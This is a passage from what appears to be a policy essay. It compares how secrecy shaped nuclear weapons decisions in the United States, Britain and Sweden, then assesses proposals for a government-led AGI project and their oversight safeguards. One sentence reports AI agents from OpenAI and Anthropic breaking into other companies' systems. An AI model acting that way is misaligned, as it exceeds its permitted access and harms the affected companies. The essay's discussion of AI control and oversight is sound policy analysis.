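In *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) and his four colleagues told Truman they all agreed that public discussion was inescapable, necessary and desirable. They said that discussing the general principles would give away no secrets, because physicists everywhere knew them. They also thought nobody could hide a large program, and warned that without a presidential statement the public would hear about it through leaks and "irresponsible conjecture."

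Smyth also argued that a decision against the bomb "is more easily reversed than a one to go ahead full speed." He wanted Truman to announce a decision against it, reopen talks on international control, and review the decision early if the talks failed.

The General Advisory Committee had also asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy. McMahon, who wanted the bomb built immediately, argued just as strongly for informing the public. He suggested that Truman address the United Nations, and told him the people of New York were entitled to know that an innocent-looking merchant ship might carry a Soviet Super into their harbor. In 1945 the scientists who wanted more openness had mostly opposed bombing a city without warning, but four years later people on both sides of the hydrogen bomb debate wanted the President to explain the weapon to the public.

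Some participants preferred secrecy. Karl Compton, who had sat on the Interim Committee and now supported the Super, feared that public debate would alert the Soviet Union. The physicist Hans Bethe, who opposed it, feared that public debate would start an arms race. Szilard also opposed the Super, but thought the public would not be ready to judge it until the government had made Moscow a generous peace offer.

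### Senator Johnson's disclosure

On November 1 Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado appeared on the television program *Court of Current Issues* to debate whether the atomic program had too much secrecy. Johnson, who had sponsored the War Department's bill in 1945 and now sat on the Joint Committee, argued that it did not. He complained that scientists had a passion for telling everything they knew. As an example of what they might give away, he told viewers that scientists were trying to make a "superbomb" with a thousand times the effect of the one dropped on Nagasaki, and called this "the big secret."

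Few people noticed the story at first, but the *Washington Post* put it on its front page on November 18. Truman was furious and ordered government employees and scientific advisers not to speak publicly on the subject. Rumors spread anyway, and *Time* reported that Washington tipsters were talking about a hydrogen bomb.

Wellerstein has read the surviving transcript and thinks Johnson was rambling to win an argument. Without that blunder, the public would probably have learned nothing until Truman had decided. Even afterward, people could learn only that the weapon might be possible and very powerful. The government had not published the advisers' reports, the odds of success or the number of atomic bombs the country had. People outside government could argue freely, but those who knew most could not answer them. Harold Urey, the chemist who had discovered deuterium, publicly urged Truman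 to build the bomb, and so did several senators.

Even George Kennan, the State Department's chief policy planner, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had or how powerful they were, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books.

The hydrogen bomb decision formally involved about 39 people: nine members of the General Advisory Committee, five of the Atomic Energy Commission and eighteen of the Joint Committee, plus the four Joint Chiefs, the Secretaries of State and Defense, and the President. Aides, planners and scientists who lobbied privately may have brought the total to a hundred or so. The group was still tiny, but it was more representative than the one that chose to bomb Hiroshima, and many of its members argued against the weapon before the country had committed to building it.

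### Seven minutes at the White House

Truman gave the question to a committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Johnson had the military's support. In *The United States Military Position*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it "would be intolerable" for only the Soviet Union to have the weapon. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer but was not persuaded, and asked an associate how anyone could get "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

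The committee met twice, on December 22 and January 31, and recommended going ahead at least as far as a test. Lilienthal signed reluctantly. They took the recommendation to Truman that day, and he approved it in a seven-minute meeting. According to Lilienthal's diary, Truman told him that they could have reexamined the question quietly if Senator Johnson had not spoken, but that with so much excitement in Congress he had no alternative.

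Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably forced Truman to act. Galison and Bernstein think his decision was virtually inevitable, given his own inclinations, his respect for Acheson and his worry about Congress. They also find that he already wanted to build the bomb when he imposed silence in November. Truman may have blamed the leak partly to make the decision easier for Lilienthal to accept. A quieter process probably would not have led him to refuse.

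In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced that the Commission would go on developing every kind of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb, until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control. His letter to Lilienthal ordered that nobody release more official information without his approval. According to Foster's later memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, the letter also directed the government to develop the bomb's casing and the means of delivering it at the same time.

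### What the public was not told in March

Truman had formally approved only a program to find out whether the weapon would work. The committee asked in its report whether even that would prejudge later decisions, such as whether to stockpile the weapon. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's review of strategy that spring, repeated the question. Acheson had wanted the report to explicitly defer any decision on production, but he gave way to Louis Johnson.

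The deferral lasted 38 days. On February 1, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs had attended a secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos in 1946, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that the case definitely influenced Truman's next directive. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs could have told the Soviets much, since almost nothing useful was known in 1946. On March 10, Truman secretly ordered preparations to produce hydrogen bombs before anyone knew how to make one.

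The public had no way to object to that order, and by then its opinion had shifted. In a poll taken around the time of the January announcement, 73 percent supported developing the bomb and 18 percent opposed it, but respondents split almost evenly on whether to seek an agreement with Moscow first. In March, 68 percent wanted to seek international control before proceeding and 23 percent did not. Most of them expected the attempt to fail, but the public had come to prefer something close to what Dean and Strauss had proposed in November, which Truman had not tried.

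Robert Bacher, a former commissioner, implied that an open discussion might have led to the opposite decision. The January poll suggests that it would not have, though it might have led to an offer to Stalin first. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb from 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness and would have carried on. His view is a strong reason to doubt the policy of renouncing the weapon by example, but it is weaker evidence on whether a mutual test ban could have worked.

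Secrecy also hindered the program. Los Alamos needed theoretical physicists because Teller's design had serious problems, but in March the Commission barred its employees and consultants from discussing even unclassified technical aspects of the weapon. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, asked for an official statement about the real state of the work so that he could recruit. He thought Stalin, whom he called "Uncle Joe," would learn very little from it. Physicists found a workable design in 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb the following August.

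### Six British ministers

Clement Attlee, who became prime minister in July 1945, dealt with atomic energy through a small group of ministers known as Gen 75. The group approved a reactor to make plutonium that December. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who sat on the government's advisory committee, had written a paper arguing against a British bomb. Attlee dismissed it as the work of a distinguished scientist who was a layman on political and military problems.

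Objections inside the government were harder to dismiss. In October 1946 Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, who ran the Board of Trade, argued in Gen 75 that Britain could not afford a uranium enrichment plant. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, arrived late and swung the meeting in favor of the plant. Michael Perrin, an official who attended, remembered him saying that Britain must have the bomb "whatever it costs" and with a Union Jack on top of it. Bevin had just had an unpleasant conversation with James Byrnes, and said he did not want any later Foreign Secretary to be spoken to as Byrnes had spoken to him.

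On January 8, 1947, a new group of ministers, Gen 163, took the decision on the bomb itself. Its members were Attlee, Bevin, Herbert Morrison, A. V. Alexander, Lord Addison and John Wilmot. Attlee left out Dalton and Cripps. Lord Portal, who ran the production program, offered the group a choice of building no bomb, building one through the ordinary departments, or building one under special arrangements for the utmost secrecy. They chose the last. The group never met again, and Attlee did not put the decision to the full Cabinet. Nine days before the meeting, Britain had voted at the United Nations for international control of atomic energy.

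Bevin told the meeting that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly," and that it had to develop the weapon unless an effective international system prohibited it. Attlee later gave an interviewer a reason that had more to do with security, saying that the United States might have withdrawn into isolation again and that Britain could not put itself wholly in American hands. This was a serious concern in 1947 because Congress had ended the wartime exchange of atomic information the year before, and the North Atlantic Treaty was still two years away.

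According to the political scientist John Mackintosh, Attlee said he kept the argument from the full Cabinet because he thought some of his colleagues were not fit to be trusted with secrets of this kind. Attlee had grounds to worry about leaks, but Dalton and Cripps already knew about the reactor and the plan for a uranium plant. Keeping them out of Gen 163 protected the proposal from two ministers who were likely to oppose it. Meanwhile Fuchs, who had moved to the British research center at Harwell, was helping the bomb's designers and still passing secrets to Moscow.

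The government told Parliament of the decision sixteen months after making it, in an exchange that took about a minute. On May 12, 1948, the Labour member George Jeger, by arrangement, asked Alexander, the Minister of Defence, whether he was satisfied with progress on modern weapons. Alexander replied that all types, "including atomic weapons, are being developed." When Jeger asked for more, Alexander said that giving further details would not be in the public interest. According to Margaret Gowing, who wrote the project's official history, total secrecy had become a nuisance to the people in charge. The press paid little attention, and the government asked editors not to publish details.

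Parliament approved the money as part of the Ministry of Supply's budget, where members could not see what it was for. When Churchill returned to power in 1951, he discovered that Attlee's government had spent nearly £100 million on the project without telling Parliament. Gowing describes his reaction as a mixture of admiration, envy and shock. Members had known since 1948 that a program existed, and any of them could have pressed for a debate, but they did not know its cost. By the time Churchill learned it, the bomb was less than a year from its first test.

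Britain held that test off the coast of Australia in October 1952. The Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, had agreed to it in 1950 without consulting his cabinet. He alone accepted the risk to Australians, for a program that British voters had never debated.

### Sweden's open argument

Sweden also began its nuclear weapons research in secret. Within weeks of Hiroshima, its military asked FOA, the new defense research institute, to find out what it could about the bomb. A partly state-owned company formed in 1947 developed reactors that ran on Swedish uranium, which would allow Sweden to make plutonium without a foreign supplier's permission. FOA studied how Sweden could produce weapons, and the public knew almost nothing about this work.

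The military made the question public because it wanted support. In 1954 the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly recommended nuclear weapons. Sweden belonged to no alliance and lay close to the Soviet Union, and his staff thought that a few small bombs could destroy an invasion fleet in its ports or troops on a beach. The Conservatives agreed, and so did Herbert Tingsten, editor of the country's leading liberal newspaper, *Dagens Nyheter*. Opponents argued that a bomb would make Sweden a target, and that a small country building one would encourage others to do the same.

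The governing Social Democrats disagreed about the bomb. Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first leaned toward acquiring it, while his Foreign Minister, Östen Undén, firmly opposed it. The party's women's federation came out against it in 1956. A campaign group formed to oppose it, writers published books on the subject, and a petition collected about 95,000 signatures. Polls in 1957 found Swedes fairly evenly divided, but by the late 1960s a large majority was against the bomb.

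Erlander dealt with the split by putting off the decision. In 1958 FOA offered the government two research programs, one on protection against nuclear weapons and one on designing them, and the government paid only for the first. In 1959 a party working group, chaired by Erlander with Olof Palme as secretary, recommended that Sweden wait, continue research on protection and keep its "freedom of action." The party adopted this position in 1960. The military gradually lost interest, partly because a bomb would have competed for money with aircraft and ships. In 1968 Parliament settled on a defense policy without nuclear weapons, and that August Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them.

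Research on "protection" against nuclear weapons included some study of how they work, because engineers who design shelters need to know what a bomb does. FOA scientists calculated how nuclear explosives behave and experimented with plutonium. The historian Thomas Jonter, who studied the declassified files, finds that this work went well beyond defense against an attack and brought Sweden closer to being able to build a bomb. It wound down only around 1972. When a Swedish technical magazine revealed its extent in 1985, the government ordered an inquiry, which largely cleared FOA of exceeding its instructions, though these had been vague enough to allow almost anything short of construction. Voters had taken part in the decision not to build a bomb, but few knew how much preparation the government was still paying for.

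A government commission reported in 1994 that Sweden, while publicly neutral, had secretly prepared to receive military help from NATO countries. American policy from 1960 was to discourage a Swedish bomb, but it also envisaged helping Sweden if the Soviet Union attacked. Swedish citizens were debating whether a country that stood alone needed a bomb, without knowing that some of their leaders expected outside help.

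### What deliberation changed

| | Hydrogen bomb | British bomb | Swedish bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Truman, on the advice of three officials | Six ministers | Government, parties and parliament |
| How citizens learned of the question | A senator's slip on television | One answer in Parliament, after the decision | Public reports and party debates |
| Could opponents reach the deciders? | Yes, through official committees | Some ministers were shut out | Yes, through parties, the press and petitions |
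| What stayed secret | Advisers' reports, stockpile, March order | Cost and scale | Extent of research, ties to NATO countries |
| Result | Tested in 1952 | Tested in 1952 | No weapon |

The three countries differed in ways that would have mattered however the decisions were made, so comparing them does not show that open debate prevents weapons programs. The United States was competing with a hostile power that had just built an atomic bomb. Britain had global commitments and had recently been cut off by its American ally. Sweden was small, had no empire to defend, and could hope for American help without asking for it in public. Washington also sold Sweden reactor technology and fuel on condition that they be used for peaceful purposes, which made a domestic program look expensive.

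Britain is a better test case because it later made a similar decision more openly. In July 1954 Churchill put the hydrogen bomb to his full Cabinet. Harry Crookshank, the Leader of the House of Commons, protested that ministers had been given no warning. The Cabinet discussed the bomb over several meetings before approving it. The government announced the decision in February 1955, before any British hydrogen bomb test, and the Commons debated it in March. Many Labour members abstained, but the policy survived. A Cabinet debate in 1947 would probably also have ended in approval, given Bevin's influence and the fears about American isolation.

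Switzerland went further than Sweden in consulting its citizens. In 1962 Swiss voters rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons by almost two to one. The next year they turned down a proposal to require a referendum before the country acquired any. Switzerland never built a bomb, but its voters had deliberately left the government free to do so, which shows that public participation does not reliably lead to restraint.

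Deliberation probably affected the timing of Sweden's decision more than anything else. Around 1955 the Supreme Commander wanted the bomb, the Prime Minister was sympathetic and public opinion was divided. A small committee like Gen 163 might well have approved it then. Because Erlander had to hold his party together in public, he postponed the decision, and by the time Sweden had to make it, the military had other priorities and a treaty was available. Nobody can know whether a secret Swedish program would have survived the same changes, but it would have had factories, and staff and officers to defend it, as the Manhattan Project did at Oak Ridge and Hanford in 1944.

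Britain had no such delay. Dalton and Cripps objected to the cost, an argument that a poor country should have heard in 1947, but Attlee's procedure let six ministers decide before anyone could ask for the figures. In the United States, Smyth proposed a refusal that could later be reversed, and Acheson proposed a pause before production. Both lost to people who thought that waiting would give the Soviet Union a lead. That fear was reasonable because the Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb too. It justified moving quickly and may have justified hiding designs, but it did not require keeping the March order from the Americans who would pay for the bombs and live with the Soviet response.

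## Proposals for a government-led AGI project

People who want the United States government to take charge of advanced AI often call for a new Manhattan Project. Most mean a program to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, or *superintelligence*, which is AI much smarter than people. But the phrase covers several plans, and only some would repeat the secrecy of the 1942 project.

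### Four things called a Manhattan Project for AI

| What people mean | Who builds the AI | What citizens know | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret state project | The government and its contractors | Nothing until officials announce it | The atomic bomb, 1942–1945 |
| A public state program | Government agencies, universities and companies | The aim, the budget and who is in charge | The Apollo Moon landings |
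| State direction of private companies | Companies, under government contracts or orders | That the companies work for the government, but often not on what | Military aircraft from Boeing and Lockheed Martin |
| A slogan | Whoever was building it before | Everything in the press release | A "moonshot" in a company's advertising |

The Manhattan Project also partly involved state direction of private companies, which built and ran most of its plants, as DuPont did at Hanford under an Army contract. Who employs the engineers therefore matters less for legitimacy than who authorized the work and who knows about it. A government could run an AGI laboratory openly or direct private companies in secret.

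Comparisons between AI and the Manhattan Project are easy to find. Malmgren's (2026) *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, an essay for the website UnHerd, makes one in its title. McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that when President Trump launched the science program in November 2025, members of his administration compared it to both the Manhattan Project, which was secret, and Apollo, which was televised.

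### Aschenbrenner's "The Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the most detailed proposal in June 2024. *Situational Awareness* is a 165-page essay on where he thought AI was heading. He now runs a hedge fund, which Fortune (2025) put at $1.5 billion, so he has a financial stake in some of his forecasts.

*IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects it to begin as the atomic project did, when officials ignored Szilard until most scientists came to believe that a bomb was possible. In his scenario, AI will keep improving, and a frightening demonstration, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, will alarm Washington. Congress will then appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading companies will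 "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge their efforts, and a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site.

He doesn't think this requires literal nationalization, though he says it might happen. He expects something closer to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the firms that own the big data centers. He admits that this would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction. Companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess an assembled one.

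Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a forecast, but he also calls the Project the only sane option. He argues in part that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful military weapon in existence, and that democracies long ago decided that elected governments should control such weapons. A chief executive who controlled it alone might be able to overthrow the government. He adds that courts, laws and customs have restrained the American state for centuries, while the AI companies' governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested." He is probably thinking of OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.

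The history of the bomb only partly supports this argument. Truman had the authority to stop the bombing of Hiroshima, but putting an elected official in charge does little good if information doesn't reach them.

The rest of the case concerns theft and safety. Aschenbrenner thinks that China could easily steal the companies' algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), and that no private company can protect them against a determined state. To prevent this, he would accept harsh measures: extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a room built for handling secret intelligence) and less freedom for researchers to leave. On safety, he argues that competing companies will rush, while a single project could use part of its lead to solve problems before continuing. He thinks regulation would be too slow for a crisis that changes every week. He is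 also not confident that the government would be competent.

He does not propose to hide the Project from Congress. In a footnote, he writes that neither Congress nor the Vice President knew about the Manhattan Project, and adds, "We probably shouldn't repeat that here." He suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. His history is slightly wrong, since a few congressional leaders and Vice President Wallace did know, but the lesson he draws is right. The main text has only one sentence on the subject, which says that Congress will likely have to be involved because of the money and "for checks-and-balances." He leaves the details for later.

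Abroad, he wants a coalition of democracies that would include Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries. He compares the coalition to the Quebec Agreement and hopes the allies would help check how the United States used superintelligence. Other countries, including dictatorships, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the coalition would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects. He models this offer on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and on Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

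So far, the government has done little of what Aschenbrenner predicted. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 check of his forecasts, reports that most of his technical and infrastructure predictions were doing well. But the companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the democracies had not formed a coalition. The government had not used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President put federal orders first in line, for anything like the Project. His deadline of 2027 or 2028 has not passed, so the forecast could still come true.

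### The Commission's recommendation and nationalization

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on China, recommended in its 2024 annual report that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The report came out five months after Aschenbrenner's essay. The Commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give the industry's supplies a "DX rating," the highest priority under federal purchasing rules, which requires manufacturers to fill those orders before any others.

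In the table's terms, this is state direction of private companies with public money. The Commission did not ask for secrecy, but it also did not say who would run the program, who would own the resulting AI, or what would count as a reason to stop. Its proposal has one procedural advantage over the 1942 project because it starts with Congress.

Others have called for the government to take over the companies altogether. The entrepreneur Charles Jennings argued in *Politico* in 2023 that nationalization was the only way to control AI. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a partial American precedent. It made the government the owner of the country's fissionable material and nearly all the plants that produced it, but the government had already paid for those plants.

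Taking over private AI companies would mean compensating their shareholders, and the President probably couldn't do it without Congress. In 1952, Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress. An open nationalization would therefore almost certainly require a vote, though a nominally voluntary merger that companies accepted under pressure might not.

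### What the government has done

Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) describes the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American research. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the Department is to combine federal scientific data and supercomputers into one platform where researchers can train models, test hypotheses and automate experiments.

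The comparison between Genesis and the Manhattan Project is mostly rhetorical. Researchers applied openly. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that in July 2026 the Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, quantum computing and new materials. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. The article puts the federal commitment at over $5 billion and reports that some scientists worry that weeding out weak projects quickly will hurt long-term research. Genesis is a public state program, but it aims to use AI for science rather than to build AGI.

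Trump's policy toward AI companies has been even lighter. In June 2026 he signed an order on cybersecurity and AI. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that it asks companies to give federal agencies a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

On September 29, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Trump and six technology companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement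 is voluntary. The companies promised four layers of control.

1. They will monitor what their models can do, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep the models from hacking into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team will check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator will check it as well.
4. An independent committee of each company's board will oversee the whole arrangement.

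Trump called the accord "morally binding" and almost like a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms for companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and prescribes no testing method. The accord allows for its promises to become law later, but until then it sets no penalty for companies that break them.

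Some people would like the White House to use such agreements to steer the industry. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece, proposes a second accord under which each company would use at least 75 percent of its computing power to serve users rather than improve its own AI. Evaluators from the first accord would check compliance. The government would then be directing private research through an agreement that Congress had not voted on.

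### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The Force is a committee that will study AI in general, though its name suggests a weapons program. Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean "artificial intelligence," and on the day of the accord he ordered federal agencies to do the same.

Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Defense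 Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. Officials told the *Journal* that the Force would leave managing risk mainly to the industry.

The Force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the government's responsibilities, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. If the 120 days began on the day of the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027. Trump can extend the Force's work or transfer its functions to an agency. The Force had not published a report by the end of November. Trump's latest comment on the subject was that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term "Super Intelligence" mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'*.

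Clayton explained the hurry by telling the *Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," a concern Vannevar Bush would have recognized. But Trump told the executives in September that the United States has "a very big lead." If Trump is right, the government has more time to consult people about AI than Roosevelt thought he had about the bomb.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the task force's job as coordinating prosecutions and protecting American AI from foreign states and criminals. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche promising that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators."

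### Is there already a secret project?

There is no public evidence that the United States government is running its own AGI project, openly or in secret. Everything it has announced leaves building AI to companies. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that the Force "will not function as an AI research laboratory."

Most Americans in 1943 had no public evidence of the Manhattan Project, but a secret program on that scale would still leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing research on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this meant a bomb program. An AGI project would need many of the best-known researchers in a small field, and huge amounts of chips and electricity. If several hundred of those researchers stopped publishing and left their companies within a few months, their colleagues would notice.

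This reasoning can exclude a large separate project, but not a small classified one or a secret contract under which a company's existing staff do some government work in the same buildings as before. Aschenbrenner's version would begin much like such a contract, and outsiders would find it the hardest to detect.

### Objections on trust and concentrated power

Chessen and Martell (2025) responded to the Commission's recommendation in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, published on the legal website Lawfare. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, so neither is hostile to the national security establishment. They agree that the United States needs to lead in AGI, but they object that secret, centralized development would put power in the hands of a few people,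 when democracy depends on spreading it. They also argue that nothing would do more to make the public suspicious of AI.

They also doubt that AGI will work like a bomb. A country can win a race to a single weapon, but they expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, whose benefits go to the country that applies it most widely. A crash program would also have the United States compete with China at building power plants and data centers quickly, which China does well. They would prefer a public program modeled on Apollo, under civilian control and aimed at uses such as medicine and education, with money for safety research, energy and alternative technical approaches.

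Chessen and Martell's main evidence on trust is nuclear power. By their count it has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but it lost the public's confidence because of its association with weapons and the fear of radiation. The example is weaker than they suggest, because most Americans approved of the bombings just after learning of the secrecy, and opposition to power plants grew much later, partly because of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The argument about concentrated power does not depend on this example. If AGI gives great advantages to whoever controls it, a few officials acting without oversight are a danger whether or not the public trusts them.

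Aschenbrenner would reply that power over AGI will be concentrated anyway, in the hands of either a president or a chief executive. An Apollo-style program doesn't really resolve this problem. Chessen and Martell explain how the government could spread the benefits of AI, but not who would command the most capable system or how the program could stay open while protecting its weights from theft. Their proposal is also expensive. They estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each took about 0.4 percent of national output a year, which would now be about $100 billion. Genesis's total funding is about a twentieth of that annual amount.

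A paper by RAND researchers, summarized in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), recommends that the United States keep its options open because nobody knows how the next stage of AI will go. The government would pay now for things that would be useful in many cases, such as better knowledge of what AI systems can do, technology for verifying agreements with other countries, and emergency plans. Jack Clark, who wrote the summary, is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that a government project would absorb. Like Sweden's "freedom of action," this approach would allow time for debate, but it would also give officials a prepared plan that they could carry out in a hurry.

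### Bostrom's alternative

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a model he calls open global investment, in which private companies would keep developing AGI but people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The companies would follow rules set by their home country's government and would need stronger corporate governance than ordinary firms. Bostrom presents this as a practical alternative to a national crash program or a new international laboratory. It could start quickly because stock markets and company law already exist.

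The Manhattan Project gave people outside the United States and Britain nothing, and by that standard the offer is generous. A Brazilian pension fund that owned part of an American AI company would share the profits, and governments with money in the company would have less reason to race against it. But the people with the most money would get the most shares, and many people would get none. A shareholder's consent also differs from a citizen's, because someone can own stock in a company and still think it has no right to build a system that might get out of control. Small investors also could not stop the American government from taking charge in an emergency, when control would matter most.

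### Safety inside a single project

Aschenbrenner claims that a single project would be safer because its leaders could slow down without being overtaken. That is plausible for American rivals, but merging the American companies would still leave China as a competitor. In his own example, the project's leaders are considering a three-month delay in training when they learn that China has stolen their model weights. They would face the same pressure that he thinks makes private companies unsafe.

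A single project could also concentrate mistakes. Today one company's researchers can publish a flaw in another company's model, and an employee who thinks a company is reckless can join a competitor. Both would be much harder inside one secure site. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also warns that a national project built from existing parts could bring Chinese sabotage devices into its data centers, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. The project would have to either use the existing parts or wait for safer ones.

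A centralized project would therefore need safety features that rival companies and outside researchers now partly provide:

- protection for the weights, and checks on the hardware before anyone relies on it;
- evaluators from outside the project who have clearance to see everything;
- an official with the power to halt training who does not also answer for the schedule;
- records of the orders that people give to the most capable systems, so that someone can later find out who used them and for what.

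A way to halt the project is the hardest part to get right. Groves was responsible for both the Manhattan Project's schedule and its handling of dissent. The four layers of the White House accord could be a starting point for a government project, but a company's board would no longer be the right place for the fourth. If the government ran the work, a committee appointed by the President would be overseeing the President.

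### What the Project leaves unanswered

Only Aschenbrenner's plan is detailed enough to test against the five questions set out at the beginning. It does better than the Manhattan Project on some of them.

He expects Congress to fund the project and suggests Senate confirmation for its leaders. But Congress also voted for the Manhattan Project's money in 1944. He doesn't say whether members would vote on building superintelligence or only on the budget for chips and power. He expects officials to act in a hurry once they are frightened. A Congress that has already spent hundreds of billions on data centers would find it as hard to refuse the rest of the money as the leaders briefed in 1944 did.

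Aschenbrenner has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the weights of a superintelligence would give it to every government and terrorist group able to run it. But that reason justifies hiding only designs and weights, not how capable the systems are, what risks the researchers have found, or what the government plans to do with them. Someone has to decide what stays secret, as Groves did in the Manhattan Project, and Aschenbrenner does not propose anyone for that role.

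Aschenbrenner also provides no way for objections to reach the people in charge, though he wants a chain of command serious enough to make hard decisions. A safety researcher on the project might believe that the next training run could go badly wrong. She would work in a SCIF, agents would monitor her, and she would have given up some of her freedom to resign. If her supervisor disagreed, she couldn't take her evidence to a newspaper, a university or a rival laboratory.

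He has thought more about people abroad than most of Roosevelt's advisers did. The coalition might give allied governments a real say, and other countries would be offered terms rather than taken by surprise. But the Quebec Agreement is an awkward model, since the two leaders kept it secret and its veto lasted less than five years. Countries outside the coalition would give up their own programs in exchange for a promise and a share of the benefits, and he writes that the United States may need to enforce this. They would have to trust a government that would already have a decisive weapon by the time they learned whether it kept its word. In 1946, Stalin rejected terms that required much the same trust.

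The plan is weakest on review and reversal. Aschenbrenner relies on the checks that already restrain the American government, including generals who refuse illegal orders. Yet he also argues that a chief executive could stage a coup without his employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president whose project had automated its staff and much of the army could do the same. A check that depends on people refusing to cooperate fails when the government no longer needs those people. Aschenbrenner admits that hardly anyone has worked out what the checks and balances should be, and he rightly calls the question crucial. But he treats the Project as inevitable, which leaves nobody in a position to decide against it.

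### A joint select committee

One proposal for filling part of this gap is a joint select committee of Congress on advanced AI. Such a committee has members from both houses and works on one subject, usually for a limited time. Most can only investigate and make recommendations, but Congress can give them more power in the resolution or law that creates them. In 2011, for example, Congress set up one to reduce the federal deficit and promised a vote without amendments on any bill the committee agreed on. Its twelve members failed to agree on a bill.

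The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the obvious model, but Congress created it a year after Hiroshima. Congress could create a committee on AI before a project begins. Its members could find out what the government is planning, hear from researchers whose supervisors have rejected their memos, and require a vote before the government merges companies or takes control of their most capable systems.

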